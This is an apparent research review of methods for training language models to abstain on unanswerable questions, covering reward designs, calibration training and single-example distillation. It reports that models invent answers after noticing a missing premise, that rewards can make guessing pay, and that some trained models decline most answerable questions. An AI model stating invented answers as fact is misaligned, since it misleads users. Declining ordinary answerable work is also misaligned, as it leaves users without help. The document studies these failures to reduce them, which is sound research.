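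SQuAD is also the test most like TimeQA, since both use questions about a document that may not contain the answer. On the multiple-choice tests, the 7B model's recall rose much less, from 7% to 17% on MMLU and from 3% to 14% on HellaSwag. The patchwork hypothesis predicts this difference, but those tests are also hard because a model can only detect that the right option is missing if it can work out the right answer.

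Reinforcement learning did far worse. The 1.5B model abstained on just 15 of the 3,000 SQuAD questions, 11 of them correctly. On TimeQA's own easy test, it had correctly abstained on 38% of the unanswerable questions. When asked which country no longer uses the Bowl of Hygieia, the model answered "Netherlands," although the passage says that pharmacy organizations there often use the symbol.

The model's abstentions weakly suggest that it could still tell some unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Across MMLU and HellaSwag it abstained only 15 times, but 13 of those were on unanswerable questions, compared with about two expected by chance. The version trained on TimeQA-Hard abstained 19 times and was right 3 times, which is close to chance.

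### How the reward favoured guessing

The scoring rule explains much of this failure. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, one for matching the expected answer exactly and up to one more for overlapping wording. A correct "No Answer" earned 1. Everything else earned 0, including a wrong answer, an invented answer to an unanswerable question and a needless abstention.

Let *p* be the chance that a question is answerable and *c* the chance that the model gets it right if it is. Answering then earns 2*pc* on average and abstaining earns 1 − *p*, so abstaining pays only when

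1 − *p* > 2*pc*

In the easy training set, 12.4% of questions were unanswerable. A model that could not tell which ones would do better to answer everything unless *c* was below about 7%. If half the questions were unanswerable, it would do better to abstain on everything unless *c* was above 50%.

Zhou and colleagues report that with the 12.4% mixture the model "largely ignores abstention," and that with the 50% mixture it collapsed and abstained on all 2,866 test questions. The model trained on the original mixture got about 44% of the answerable test questions exactly right. That is above the first threshold and just below the second, so the simple calculation predicts both outcomes.

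On TimeQA, however, the model had some ability to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones, contrary to the assumption in the calculation, so "largely ignores" is too strong. It abstained on 123 of the 322 unanswerable questions (38%) and on 9% of the answerable ones. Overall it abstained on 12% of the test, almost exactly the share of questions that were unanswerable, but about two-thirds of those abstentions were on answerable questions.

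The calculation also ignores the partial credit given for overlapping wording, and this credit makes answering more attractive. Judging from its average scores, the model trained on the original mixture earned about 1.15 points for each answerable question it attempted. At that rate, answering everything on the balanced mixture would earn about 0.57 points per question, and abstaining would earn 0.5. A fully trained model should therefore have kept answering, though by a small margin.

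The collapse probably began earlier in training, when the model was worse at finding answers. GRPO could not easily reverse it because a group of four "No Answer" replies gave the model no training signal, a problem Arora and colleagues described. The balanced training set was also only about a quarter the size of the original, which may have contributed.

The SQuAD result is therefore weaker evidence against reinforcement learning in general. The reward taught the model that answering is nearly always the better choice, which held for its training questions but not for a test where half the questions had no answer. Another reward might have changed the result.

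### Paying a model to name what is missing

*Abstain-R1* uses a more elaborate reward. The researchers, at the University of Minnesota, trained Qwen2.5-3B in two stages. First they fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples from twelve of the datasets in *AbstentionBench*. When a question had no answer, the example answer was "I don't know", followed by an explanation of what was missing or a request for it. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. One unanswerable problem gives an equation for *x* and then asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*.

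Apart from a point for correct formatting, the reward was:

| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know," without the right explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know," with the right explanation | 1 |

If *k* is the chance that the model's explanation is right, abstaining pays when

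(1 − *p*)(0.3 + 0.7*k*) > *p*(1 + *c*)

Because 70% of the questions are answerable, indiscriminate abstention loses points however good the explanations are. A model that gets 70% of answerable problems right should abstain once it is 63% sure that a problem has no answer, if it is certain to name the flaw correctly. If it has no idea what the flaw is, it needs to be 85% sure. The reward therefore favours abstaining for a specific reason over a general habit of saying "I don't know."

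Another 3B language model, the verifier, judged each explanation by comparing it with a reference explanation. It was very strict about mathematics, accepting 61 explanations in a sample of 174, while OpenAI's o4-mini accepted 153. The verifier accepted only two that o4-mini rejected, so the model being trained was unlikely to be rewarded for plausible but wrong explanations. However, it often received no reward for correct ones.

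The −1 penalty for a needless "I don't know" made the model abstain much less often. On the team's main test, a version trained without the penalty abstained on 82% of unanswerable questions and 36% of answerable ones. With the penalty, it abstained on 68% and 20%. *d′* was about 1.3 in both cases, so the penalty changed how readily the model abstained but not how well it distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions. The penalty was still useful because accuracy on answerable questions was 57% with it and 46% without it.

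### How much of the test was new

On the main test, which covers eight domains, training raised recall from 9% to 68%, while the false-abstention rate rose only from 19% to 20%. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't measure transfer to new domains. Although the test questions were new to the finished model, an appendix shows that they come from the same twelve datasets as the fine-tuning examples, with some extra mathematics problems added.

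The starting figure of 9% also makes the gain look bigger than it was. Before training, the model said "I don't know" to answerable questions twice as often as to unanswerable ones, which suggests that the prompt had not made the task clear to it. When the team added five worked examples to the prompt, one of them unanswerable, recall rose to 59% and false abstentions to 23% without any training. The model could evidently recognize many unanswerable questions already and needed only examples of how to respond to them.

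The results vary a great deal between domains.

| Domain | Recall before | Recall after | False abstentions before | False abstentions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6% | 69% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Social bias | 10% | 98% | 34% | 21% |
| Biology | 20% | 82% | 34% | 25% |
| Reading comprehension | 3% | 76% | 24% | 29% |
| Medicine | 0% | 53% | 5% | 11% |
| Fact-checking | 12% | 73% | 47% | 50% |
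| Ethics | 8% | 31% | 0% | 8% |
| World knowledge | 21% | 59% | 22% | 39% |

The model separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones best in mathematics, the subject of the reinforcement learning, with a *d′* of about 3.1. Social bias is next at about 2.9, while world knowledge reaches only 0.5. In world knowledge, the model declines nearly two in five answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 43% to 37%. In fact-checking, it declines half of the answerable questions, about the same as before training.

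Another experiment tests transfer better, though the paper treats it mainly as a check on its method. The team skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly, so the model trained only on mathematics problems. It identified 65% of the unanswerable questions across the eight domains, and its false-abstention rate was 12.5%, lower than the original model's. Its *d′* was about 1.5, higher than the finished model's.

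The paper does not break this result down by domain, but about a third of the test is mathematics, so we can work out a minimum. Even if this model caught every unanswerable mathematics problem, it must also have caught nearly half of the unanswerable questions in the other domains, compared with about a tenth for the original model. Those domains include questions with false premises and questions about invented species, so this looks like transfer to new subjects and probably to new kinds of ignorance.

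The mathematics-only model abstained and correctly explained what was wrong with the question in only 8.5% of unanswerable cases, compared with 55% for the finished model. This may be just because it had been given no examples of good explanations, but it may also have often detected that something was wrong without identifying what. Prompting with five examples achieved nearly as much recall as reinforcement learning, so the training may mostly have drawn out an ability that the model already had. The experiment with a single payphone problem also suggests this.

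The team also tested the finished model on three sets of multiple-choice questions that it had not trained on.

| Test set | Recall before | Recall after | False abstentions before | False abstentions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about people, places and works) | 36% | 61% | 9% | 12% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 15% | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| Carnatic music (South Indian classical music) | 40% | 46% | 35% | 39% |

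On PopQA, which mixes famous and obscure subjects, *d′* improved from 1.0 to 1.4, but recall did not improve on MMLU. The team attributes this to the exam-like style of the MMLU questions, which encourages models to answer, and notes that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, never abstained on them.

The Carnatic music result is poor evidence that abstention "transfers beyond trained domains," although the paper cites it as a sign of this. Recall and false abstentions rose by similar amounts, and *d′* went from about 0.1 to 0.2, so the model remained almost unable to tell which of these questions it should decline. If obscurity alone were enough to trigger good abstention, the model should have done well on these questions.

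The model's abstention improved a lot on some unfamiliar material and hardly at all on other material, and nothing in the reward predicts where it would improve. These mixed results rule out a uniform increase in abstention, which would have raised it on MMLU as well. They also fall well short of showing a general disposition to admit ignorance.

### A reward that sets a confidence threshold

Both rewards so far require someone to label each training question as answerable or unanswerable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a scoring rule that needs no such labels. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence level. A model that is right with probability *q* can expect

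*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is greater than zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at *t* = 0.9 it is 9. An unanswerable question needs no special treatment, since any definite answer to it is wrong and *q* is zero.

Kalai and colleagues proposed this for tests, not for training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. They also want the threshold written into each question's instructions. A model could then be more cautious when errors would do more harm, and researchers could check whether it is.

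*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used essentially this rule, with *t* = 0.5, as a training reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on three other question sets, two of which, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, require combining several facts. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B answering from memory.

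| Test set | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after | Declined before | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (trained) | 40% | 39% | 45% | 16% | 15% | 45% |
| Natural Questions | 44% | 44% | 49% | 31% | 7% | 25% |
| HotpotQA | 34% | 33% | 54% | 19% | 12% | 48% |
| MuSiQue | 11% | 8% | 65% | 16% | 25% | 76% |

On Natural Questions, wrong answers fell by 18 percentage points and correct answers hardly changed. CRaFT and GRAIT did badly on the same set after training on TriviaQA. Results there were more mixed for Qwen2.5-7B, whose wrong answers fell from 60% to 25% but whose correct answers also fell by four percentage points.

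This is good evidence that abstention can carry over to new sets of factual questions without a large rise in false abstentions. However, every case involved the same kind of ignorance, in which the model did not know a fact or could not work it out.

The reward adjusts to each question. If the model's replies to a question are a mix of wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above the group's average and become more likely. If most of its replies are correct, an abstention scores below average and becomes less likely. Whether training encourages abstention therefore depends on the model's current success rate, which nobody has to test beforehand. When Wei and colleagues added labels from such a test, the results got slightly worse, and they suggest that the labels had gone out of date during training.

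They also tried other rewards for abstaining, in a version of the task where the model could consult retrieved documents. If abstaining earns *r*, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + *r*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51% | 16% | 34% |

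Raising the break-even point from 50% to 75% should make the model decline questions it has between a 50% and a 75% chance of answering correctly. Its behaviour matched this prediction fairly well. It declined about ten more questions in every hundred and lost about six correct answers. The lost answers equalled 63% of the extra questions declined, which is within the expected range.

Wei and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems further from the training data. The original model solved 83% of them. After their version of R-Tuning on CRAG, it declined to answer 91% and solved 2%, an extreme case of a blanket shift. The TruthRL model solved 85%, declined 3% and got 13% wrong. This result mainly shows that training did no damage, although they call it strong generalization. The model still gave wrong answers to more than four-fifths of the problems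 it failed to solve, so little of its new caution about facts transferred to mathematics.

### From knowledge gaps to other kinds of ignorance

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested whether training transfers to new kinds of ignorance. They trained on 656 CRAG questions, all of which have answers, and tested on all of *AbstentionBench*, which includes questions with false premises, missing facts and unknown futures. Their method adjusts how strongly training encourages abstention on each question. If *p̂* is the share of the model's attempted answers that were correct, abstentions get an extra 1 − 2*p̂*, which is +1 when every attempt failed and −1 when every attempt succeeded.

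The adjustment made little difference. It beat the plain TruthRL reward on 17 of 31 datasets by F1, a score that combines precision and recall, but each method had only one training run, so that could easily be luck. The choice of starting model mattered much more. On a set of unanswerable arithmetic problems, every trained version of Qwen3-8B scored above 90, while the trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored about 75 to 79. Pan and colleagues suggest that Qwen was better at abstaining to begin with. High scores on tests unlike the training data may therefore come more from the original model than from the abstention training. Separating the two effects requires comparing each trained model with the same model before training.

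*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also varies the reward by question, for models that search for information before answering. It bases the reward for abstaining on the model's estimated chance of failure. To guard against the collapse seen with TimeQA, it lowers this reward towards −1 if the model abstains much more often across a batch of questions than those estimates justify. If the model abstains far too rarely, the reward rises towards 1.

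### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of teaching a model when to decline, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, taught it to state its confidence, which leaves the user to decide how much is enough. Their method, RLCR, asks for an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. The reward is

*correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as a Brier score, penalizes confident errors and hesitant correct answers. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the model does best on average by stating *q* = *p*, which earns it *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, it also pays to give the best answer available. Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence.

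They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with a set of paragraphs. In a third of the cases they removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and in another third they removed both. They then tested the model on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and graduate-level science.

The table gives two measures of the stated confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy. The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

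| Training | Calibration error: HotpotQA | Calibration error: six new sets | Ranking score: HotpotQA | Ranking score: six new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Calibration was nearly perfect on HotpotQA and much worse elsewhere, though still about twice as good as the original model's. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar tasks is "often high in an absolute sense." The ranking score hardly fell. On the new sets, the model was about as good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones as on HotpotQA, but its confidence scores were off by about 21 percentage points on average.

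A second model, trained on mathematics, transferred less well. Its ranking score fell from 0.67 on mathematics to 0.60 on other subjects, and its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

The HotpotQA result suggests that the ability to tell good answers from bad ones can transfer even when the right level of caution does not. If the model declined whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would behave roughly as intended on HotpotQA. On a new subject, the same rule would make it decline too many questions or too few, and finding out which would require testing it on questions from that subject with known answers.

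## Training on a single unanswerable problem

Several of the models described so far could already tell many unanswerable questions from answerable ones before any abstention training. Training might then only need to make a model act on that distinction, and very few examples might be enough. Li and Gu tested this by training on just one arithmetic problem, about a payphone.

The task is to find the cost of a 36-minute call when, after 16 minutes, "that price drops to $0.2 per minute." An earlier version began by giving the first rate as $0.25 per minute, which makes the answer $8. Without that sentence, the cost of the first 16 minutes is unknown. The problem comes from a collection that Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) built for *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, mostly by deleting a condition from school math problems.

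### Learning from a prompted copy

The method uses two copies of the same model. The student sees only the payphone problem. The teacher, whose weights never change, also sees a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable from the given information and to abstain if it isn't. Each training step has three parts:

1. The student writes 32 attempts at the problem.
2. At every token (a word or piece of a word) in each attempt, both copies assign a probability to each token that could come next.
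3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

After ten steps, Li and Gu test the student without the instruction. The quantity that training reduces is

loss = average over attempts of (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *s*(*v*) log [*s*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the attempt, *t* is a position in it, and *s*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token *v* at that position. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is called the "reverse" form because the student's probabilities weight the sum. The loss is therefore largest where the student gives a high probability to a token that has a low probability under the teacher.

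Suppose the student must now either guess the missing rate or give up. It assigns 90% probability to a token starting a guess and 10% to one starting an abstention, while the teacher assigns them 30% and 70%. The divergence at this token is 0.9 log 3 + 0.1 log (1/7), or about 0.79. Most of an attempt is arithmetic and filler, where the copies agree, so the average divergence for the payphone problem before training was only 0.043.

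The training uses no answer key, and nothing in it marks the problem as unanswerable, so Li and Gu call the example "unlabeled." The term is slightly inaccurate, because someone had to choose a problem with no answer.

### Results on 744 questions

The test has 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions. Of these 744 questions, 320 are new problems from the same collection as the payphone problem. The other 424 come from *AbstentionBench*, and Li and Gu call them out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. A response that never finishes reasoning counts as a failure.

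The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. The last column is the share of the 424 out-of-distribution questions that the model handled correctly, by answering or abstaining as appropriate.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Recall | Correct, of answerable questions | False-abstention rate | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Original, with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% | 77.8% |
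| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% | 78.8% |
| Trained on 672 unanswerable problems | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% | 83.3% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% | 83.3% |

Training on the payphone problem produced 158 more correct abstentions and 12 fewer correct answers, a much better tradeoff than any of the knowledge-gap methods achieved. It also shows that the model did not just start declining every question.

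It is less clear that the model got better at telling the two kinds of question apart. The original model made no false abstentions, so its *d′* is technically infinite, but counting the zero as half a false abstention gives about 2.9. After payphone training, *d′* is also about 2.9, and with the instruction alone it is about 3.2. These figures are rough because they depend on 11 or fewer false abstentions, but they are consistent with the model already separating the questions well and now needing less evidence to abstain. Li and Gu describe the change as recalibrating a "commitment threshold."

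A lower threshold would also explain why the student abstained more often than its teacher. The teacher, the original model with the instruction, abstained on 75% of the unanswerable questions, and the student abstained on 86%. Ten training steps on one unanswerable problem push the student towards abstaining, and the training includes no answerable problems to counteract this.

The paper emphasizes that training on one problem worked better than training on 1,120. But the student was also trained to copy the same teacher on the larger set, so the result doesn't compare the method with conventional training on labelled examples. About two-fifths of the 1,120 problems were solvable, and the teacher and student already mostly agreed on those. Removing them closed most of the gap. Compared with the payphone model, the model trained on the remaining 672 unanswerable problems missed 11 more unanswerable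 questions but wrongly abstained on seven fewer answerable ones, a tradeoff many users would prefer.

The larger Qwen3-8B gave similar results. Its recall rose from 48% to 86%, and its false abstentions rose from zero to 2.6%. The instruction alone gave 79% recall with no false abstentions.

Qwen3-1.7B did worse after training than with the instruction. Training raised its recall from 54% to 64%, while the instruction raised it to 70%. Its overall score was 73.1% after training and 75.5% with the instruction. During training, the score had reached 80.4% after four steps and then fallen. Li and Gu attribute the drop to growing over-caution, but the finished model wrongly declined only one of the 340 answerable questions. Most of the lost points must have come from unanswerable questions that the model handled correctly at step four but later answered or failed to finish. Ten steps suit two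 of the three models, and the method provides no way to tell in advance when to stop.

### Which examples work

Li and Gu repeated the ten steps on Qwen3-4B with other single examples to find out what the model was learning from. The "restored" payphone problem is the answerable version, with its opening sentence put back.

| Training example | Recall | Correct, of answerable questions | False-abstention rate | Length of response to unanswerable questions (tokens) |
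|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% | 4,524 |
| Payphone, rate missing | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% | 2,117 |
| Payphone, rate restored | 45.8% | 90.3% | 0.0% | 2,067 |
| Solvable problem about apples | 60.9% | 90.3% | 0.3% | 1,500 |
| Solvable algebra problem | 50.0% | 91.8% | 0.0% | 3,707 |
| Five templates without mathematics (average) | 76.7% | 85.5% | 5.4% | 5,001 |
| Solvable template without mathematics | 49.8% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 3,460 |
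| Content-free request | 76.2% | 91.5% | 0.6% | 2,958 |

The most convincing control is the answerable twin, which has the same text as the payphone problem plus one sentence. Training on it produced no gain in recall, so the gain from the payphone problem can't come from the topic, the style or the ten training steps themselves.

The templates are short questions about unspecified situations. One asks which option somebody chose "under an unstated rule." The templates contain no numbers, but training on them raised abstention on mathematics problems as well as on history and science. Training on a template that states its rule and then asks about it had almost no effect.

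The content-free request asks the model for a clear and concise answer "to a general question" but doesn't include a question. Training on it produced almost exactly the same recall and false-abstention rate as the written instruction. The simplest interpretation is that the model learned to behave as if the instruction appeared at the start of every conversation. If so, the training generalizes, but no more broadly than the instruction does.

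Li and Gu write that the extra solvable problems failed just as the twin did, but one of them, the apple problem, raised recall by 14 points, more than a third of the payphone problem's gain. In that problem, one person picks 20 apples and another picks half as many, and the task is to find how many they picked. Training on a problem can therefore increase abstention somewhat even when no fact is missing. Perhaps the instruction leads the teacher to check whether a problem is complete even when it is, and the student picks up some of that habit.

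The response lengths suggest that abstention doesn't improve simply because training shortens the reasoning, which often runs very long on unanswerable questions. Training on the answerable twin halved the length without raising recall, while training on the five templates raised recall and made responses longer on average. Results from a different training method support this. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, trained four reasoning models by reinforcement learning on labelled examples. All three of their rewards increased abstention, including a reward for accuracy alone, which barely shortened the reasoning on unanswerable questions, from 1,261 tokens to 1,170. Adding a plain length penalty cut it to 243 tokens but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by nine points.

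Li and Gu also looked for a way to pick good examples automatically. They ranked 599 unanswerable problems from the collection by how much the student and teacher disagreed before training, then trained on two from the top, two from the middle and two from the bottom. The top and middle problems worked, but the bottom two had no effect. Li and Gu attribute the failures to the bottom two being intricate puzzles on which even the teacher hesitates to abstain.

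A simpler explanation is that the bottom two problems have answers. One says that two angles of a triangle are two and three times the smallest and asks for the largest. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, so the largest is 90. The other, about sharing out bags of coins, still has a definite solution (155 coins) after the deletion. These two runs are therefore additional solvable controls, and they strengthen the case that missing information matters. They also show that the collection contains mislabelled problems. Some of the test questions come from the same collection, so a few of the "failures" to abstain may have been correct answers.

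The payphone problem ranked 541st of the 599, yet it gave the best overall score of the 17 single examples, 86.6%. The four working examples from the ranking scored between 81.7% and 83.9%, close to the instruction alone (81.9%) and the 1,120 mixed problems (82.8%). The model also gave fewer correct answers after training on any of these four than it did with the instruction or the mixed problems. One well-chosen example can probably replace the instruction, but its lead over a large training set may depend a good deal on which problem the researchers happened to feature.

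### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Before training, Qwen3-4B often wrote in its reasoning that a problem was missing information and then answered it anyway. In one test question, a man had six weeks of physical therapy at $125 an hour, and the model had to calculate the total cost. It wrote that the problem gave neither the number of sessions nor their length. It then wrote that the user probably expected a number, assumed one hour a week and answered $750.

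Li and Gu call this an override and counted how often it happened. They first gave a judge model only the reasoning and used it to classify whether the reasoning identified a flaw that ruled out a single supported answer. When it did, they checked whether the final response gave an answer anyway.

| Training steps | Gap identified, of 404 questions | Answered anyway | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
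| 0 | 316 | 135 | 42.7% |
| 2 | 342 | 52 | 15.2% |
| 5 | 350 | 30 | 8.6% |
| 10 | 356 | 16 | 4.5% |

The first two training steps undid most of the damage, which makes it unlikely that the model was learning a new skill. Other groups had seen the same behaviour in other models. Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often spot a missing premise early but "hesitate to commit to this judgment." Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified the gap within about the first quarter of their reasoning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, interrupted models partway through their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the responses that would otherwise have hit the length limit, the model could correctly abstain at one of these interruptions.

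The model identified the missing premise in 40 more cases after training, so the table doesn't quite support the paper's further claim that training left detection unchanged. The number of questions on which the model identified a gap and did not go on to answer rose from 181 to 340. Roughly four-fifths of that increase came from the model answering less often after it had identified a gap, and the rest came from it identifying gaps more often.

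Some of the extra diagnoses may reflect how the judge decided what counted as recognizing the problem. One physics question was "What is its oscillation frequency?", with no indication of what "it" was. The original model wrote that the question didn't specify a system, then settled on a standard formula, and the judge marked it as not having recognized the problem. The trained model wrote much the same thing but concluded that the question was unanswerable, and the judge credited it with recognizing the problem.

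The override rate also includes some answers that a user might have found helpful. In the physical therapy case, the original model's final response listed the missing details and stated that $750 assumed one hour a week. Kirichenko and colleagues count partial answers with clear caveats as abstention, so this response might have met their standard. The trained model listed the same missing details but gave no figure.

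The evidence that detection stayed the same comes mainly from probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. Li and Gu fitted probes to the original model to separate solvable from unanswerable problems, then applied them unchanged to the trained model. Given one problem of each type, the probes ranked the pair correctly 95.7% of the time before training and 95.5% after, averaged across the model's layers.

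So training did not change this internal signal. But the probes read the activations at the end of the reasoning, when the model had often already written that something was missing. The probe questions were also all mathematics problems, so the result doesn't show whether the same signal exists for a false premise or an unfamiliar name.

The gradient from the payphone problem had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the average gradient from unseen unanswerable problems, compared with 0.52 for its answerable twin. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This evidence is also limited because the unseen problems again came from the mathematics collection. Across the single examples, this similarity only weakly predicted how well training worked.

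The payphone gradient was almost unrelated to the safety-refusal gradient, with a similarity of −0.03. At least in this model, more frequent abstention did not lead to refusals of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. In a small behavioural check, the trained model refused none of 64 such requests and 63 of 64 harmful ones, the latter up from 60.

### How far the test lay from the payphone

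Li and Gu conclude that training changed a "domain-general" threshold. Their out-of-distribution questions cover new subjects, but 266 of the 424 are still mathematics. The others are 78 history questions and 80 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA dataset, and half of each group is answerable. The table shows the share of questions handled correctly in each subject after training on different examples.

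| Training example | Mathematics | History | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payphone, rate restored | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| Payphone, rate missing | 93% | 74% | 59% |
| Five templates without mathematics (average) | 80% | 78% | 64% |
| Content-free request | 89% | 82% | 70% |

Training on the payphone problem helped in all three subjects, which a narrow habit of declining incomplete arithmetic would not explain. It did best in mathematics, though, and the examples with no mathematics did better in history and science. With about 80 questions in each of those subjects, the differences could partly be chance. We would expect these results if the model learned both something general and something specific to mathematics from the payphone problem.

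The improvement on science questions may also have come with more abstentions on answerable ones. After training, Qwen3-4B abstained on 72.5% of the unanswerable GPQA questions, nearly three times its earlier rate. But it also made 11 false abstentions in total, and if even half of those were among the 40 answerable GPQA questions, its false abstention rate on them would be about 14%. Li and Gu report that longer training raises false abstentions on hard GPQA questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer can look much like one that lacks a premise.

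The kind of ignorance hardly changed between training and testing. Kirichenko and colleagues made their unanswerable GPQA and mathematics questions by deleting everything before the final question, and they class both as underspecified context. The payphone problem was made in nearly the same way, by removing its first sentence. As a result, "that price" refers to nothing, just like "its" in the oscillation question. A model could do well on many of these items by declining whenever a question refers back to something that isn't there. The templates are evidence against so narrow a rule because they contain no such references, but they do contain words that signal missing information, such as "unstated" and "undisclosed."

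The payphone result therefore reaches the second rung of the ladder, a new subject with the same kind of ignorance. The content-free request arguably gets closer to the third rung. That request lacks the question itself, which is more like underspecified intent than a missing premise, yet training on it still improved abstention on problems with missing premises. But the boundary between those two kinds of ignorance is blurry. The test included no false premises, unknown futures, outdated facts or matters of opinion, and the model had no tools.

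Knowledge gaps are harder because the method has no obvious way to address them. If a model is confidently wrong about what Christoph Schlingensief did for a living, the instruction to abstain won't change its answer. The teacher and student will agree, the loss will be close to zero, and the student will learn nothing. Li and Gu acknowledge that the method requires a model that already responds to an abstention prompt, and that handling factual errors the prompted teacher doesn't detect would require a stronger teacher or a way to look things up.

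Prompting can also work poorly on problems with missing premises when the mathematics is hard. Liu and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that it could reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. It abstained on 80% of unanswerable word problems but on only 47% of a harder set drawn largely from competitions. A teacher model that misses about half of such problems gives its student many fewer examples of abstaining to learn from.

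If payphone training mainly lowers the threshold for abstaining, its effect on other kinds of ignorance will depend on how well the model already separates questions it can't answer from those it can. For a kind of question with a *d′* of 1, a shift as large as Qwen3-4B's would raise recall from 47% to 86%, as it did here, but would also raise the false-abstention rate from about 14% to about 53%.

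Arora and colleagues ran a broader test on a different model, also with four billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train it to abstain on mathematics problems it could not solve, then tested it on both answerable and unanswerable questions covering all six kinds of ignorance in *AbstentionBench*. Its average F1 score was 0.47 with a prompt that encouraged answering and 0.68 with one that urged caution. An ordinary Qwen3-4B assistant scored 0.59. They describe this as "hints of generalization." About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would have scored roughly 0.62.

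## Training models to predict whether they will be right

A careful reader can see that the payphone problem is missing a price, but a question about Christoph Schlingensief's occupation is complete, so a model can use only its own memory to decide whether to decline it. Researchers can train this self-assessment directly by having a model predict whether it will answer a question correctly.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models this way. Nine have between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and the tenth, phi-4, has about 14 billion. The models' predictions improved a great deal, but on unfamiliar subjects they mostly reflected how settled a model's answer was, and a settled answer can be wrong.

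### Accuracy and consistency

The models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so Yax and colleagues could read off the probability *p* that a model gave to each option. They computed two quantities from these probabilities:

accuracy = *p*(correct option)

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

*M* is the number of options, and *H* is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one.

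Suppose a model picks the same wrong option 95% of the time on a four-option question and splits the other 5% evenly among the remaining three. The correct option gets a third of that 5%, so accuracy is about 0.02. The entropy is 0.253 and log 4 is 1.386, so consistency is 1 − 0.253/1.386, or about 0.82.

| How the model answers | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the right option 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.82 |
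| Picks the same wrong option 95% of the time | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Splits evenly between the right option and one wrong one | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Guesses evenly among all four | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that registers only how settled its answer is cannot tell the first row from the second.

### What the models learned to predict

The questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), MedMCQA (medicine) and a set of arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each had a four-option and a ten-option version, making five datasets in total. Yax and colleagues kept whole topics out of training, such as philosophy in MMLU-Pro and ophthalmology in MedMCQA. They then trained a copy of each model to predict the original model's accuracy on each question. The trained copy could no longer answer questions, so this experiment tests self-prediction rather than abstention.

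Before training, the confidence percentages the models wrote had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the held-out topics (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but that figure uses a probe that reads the models' internal activations instead of written percentages. Some of the rise may come from this change in method.

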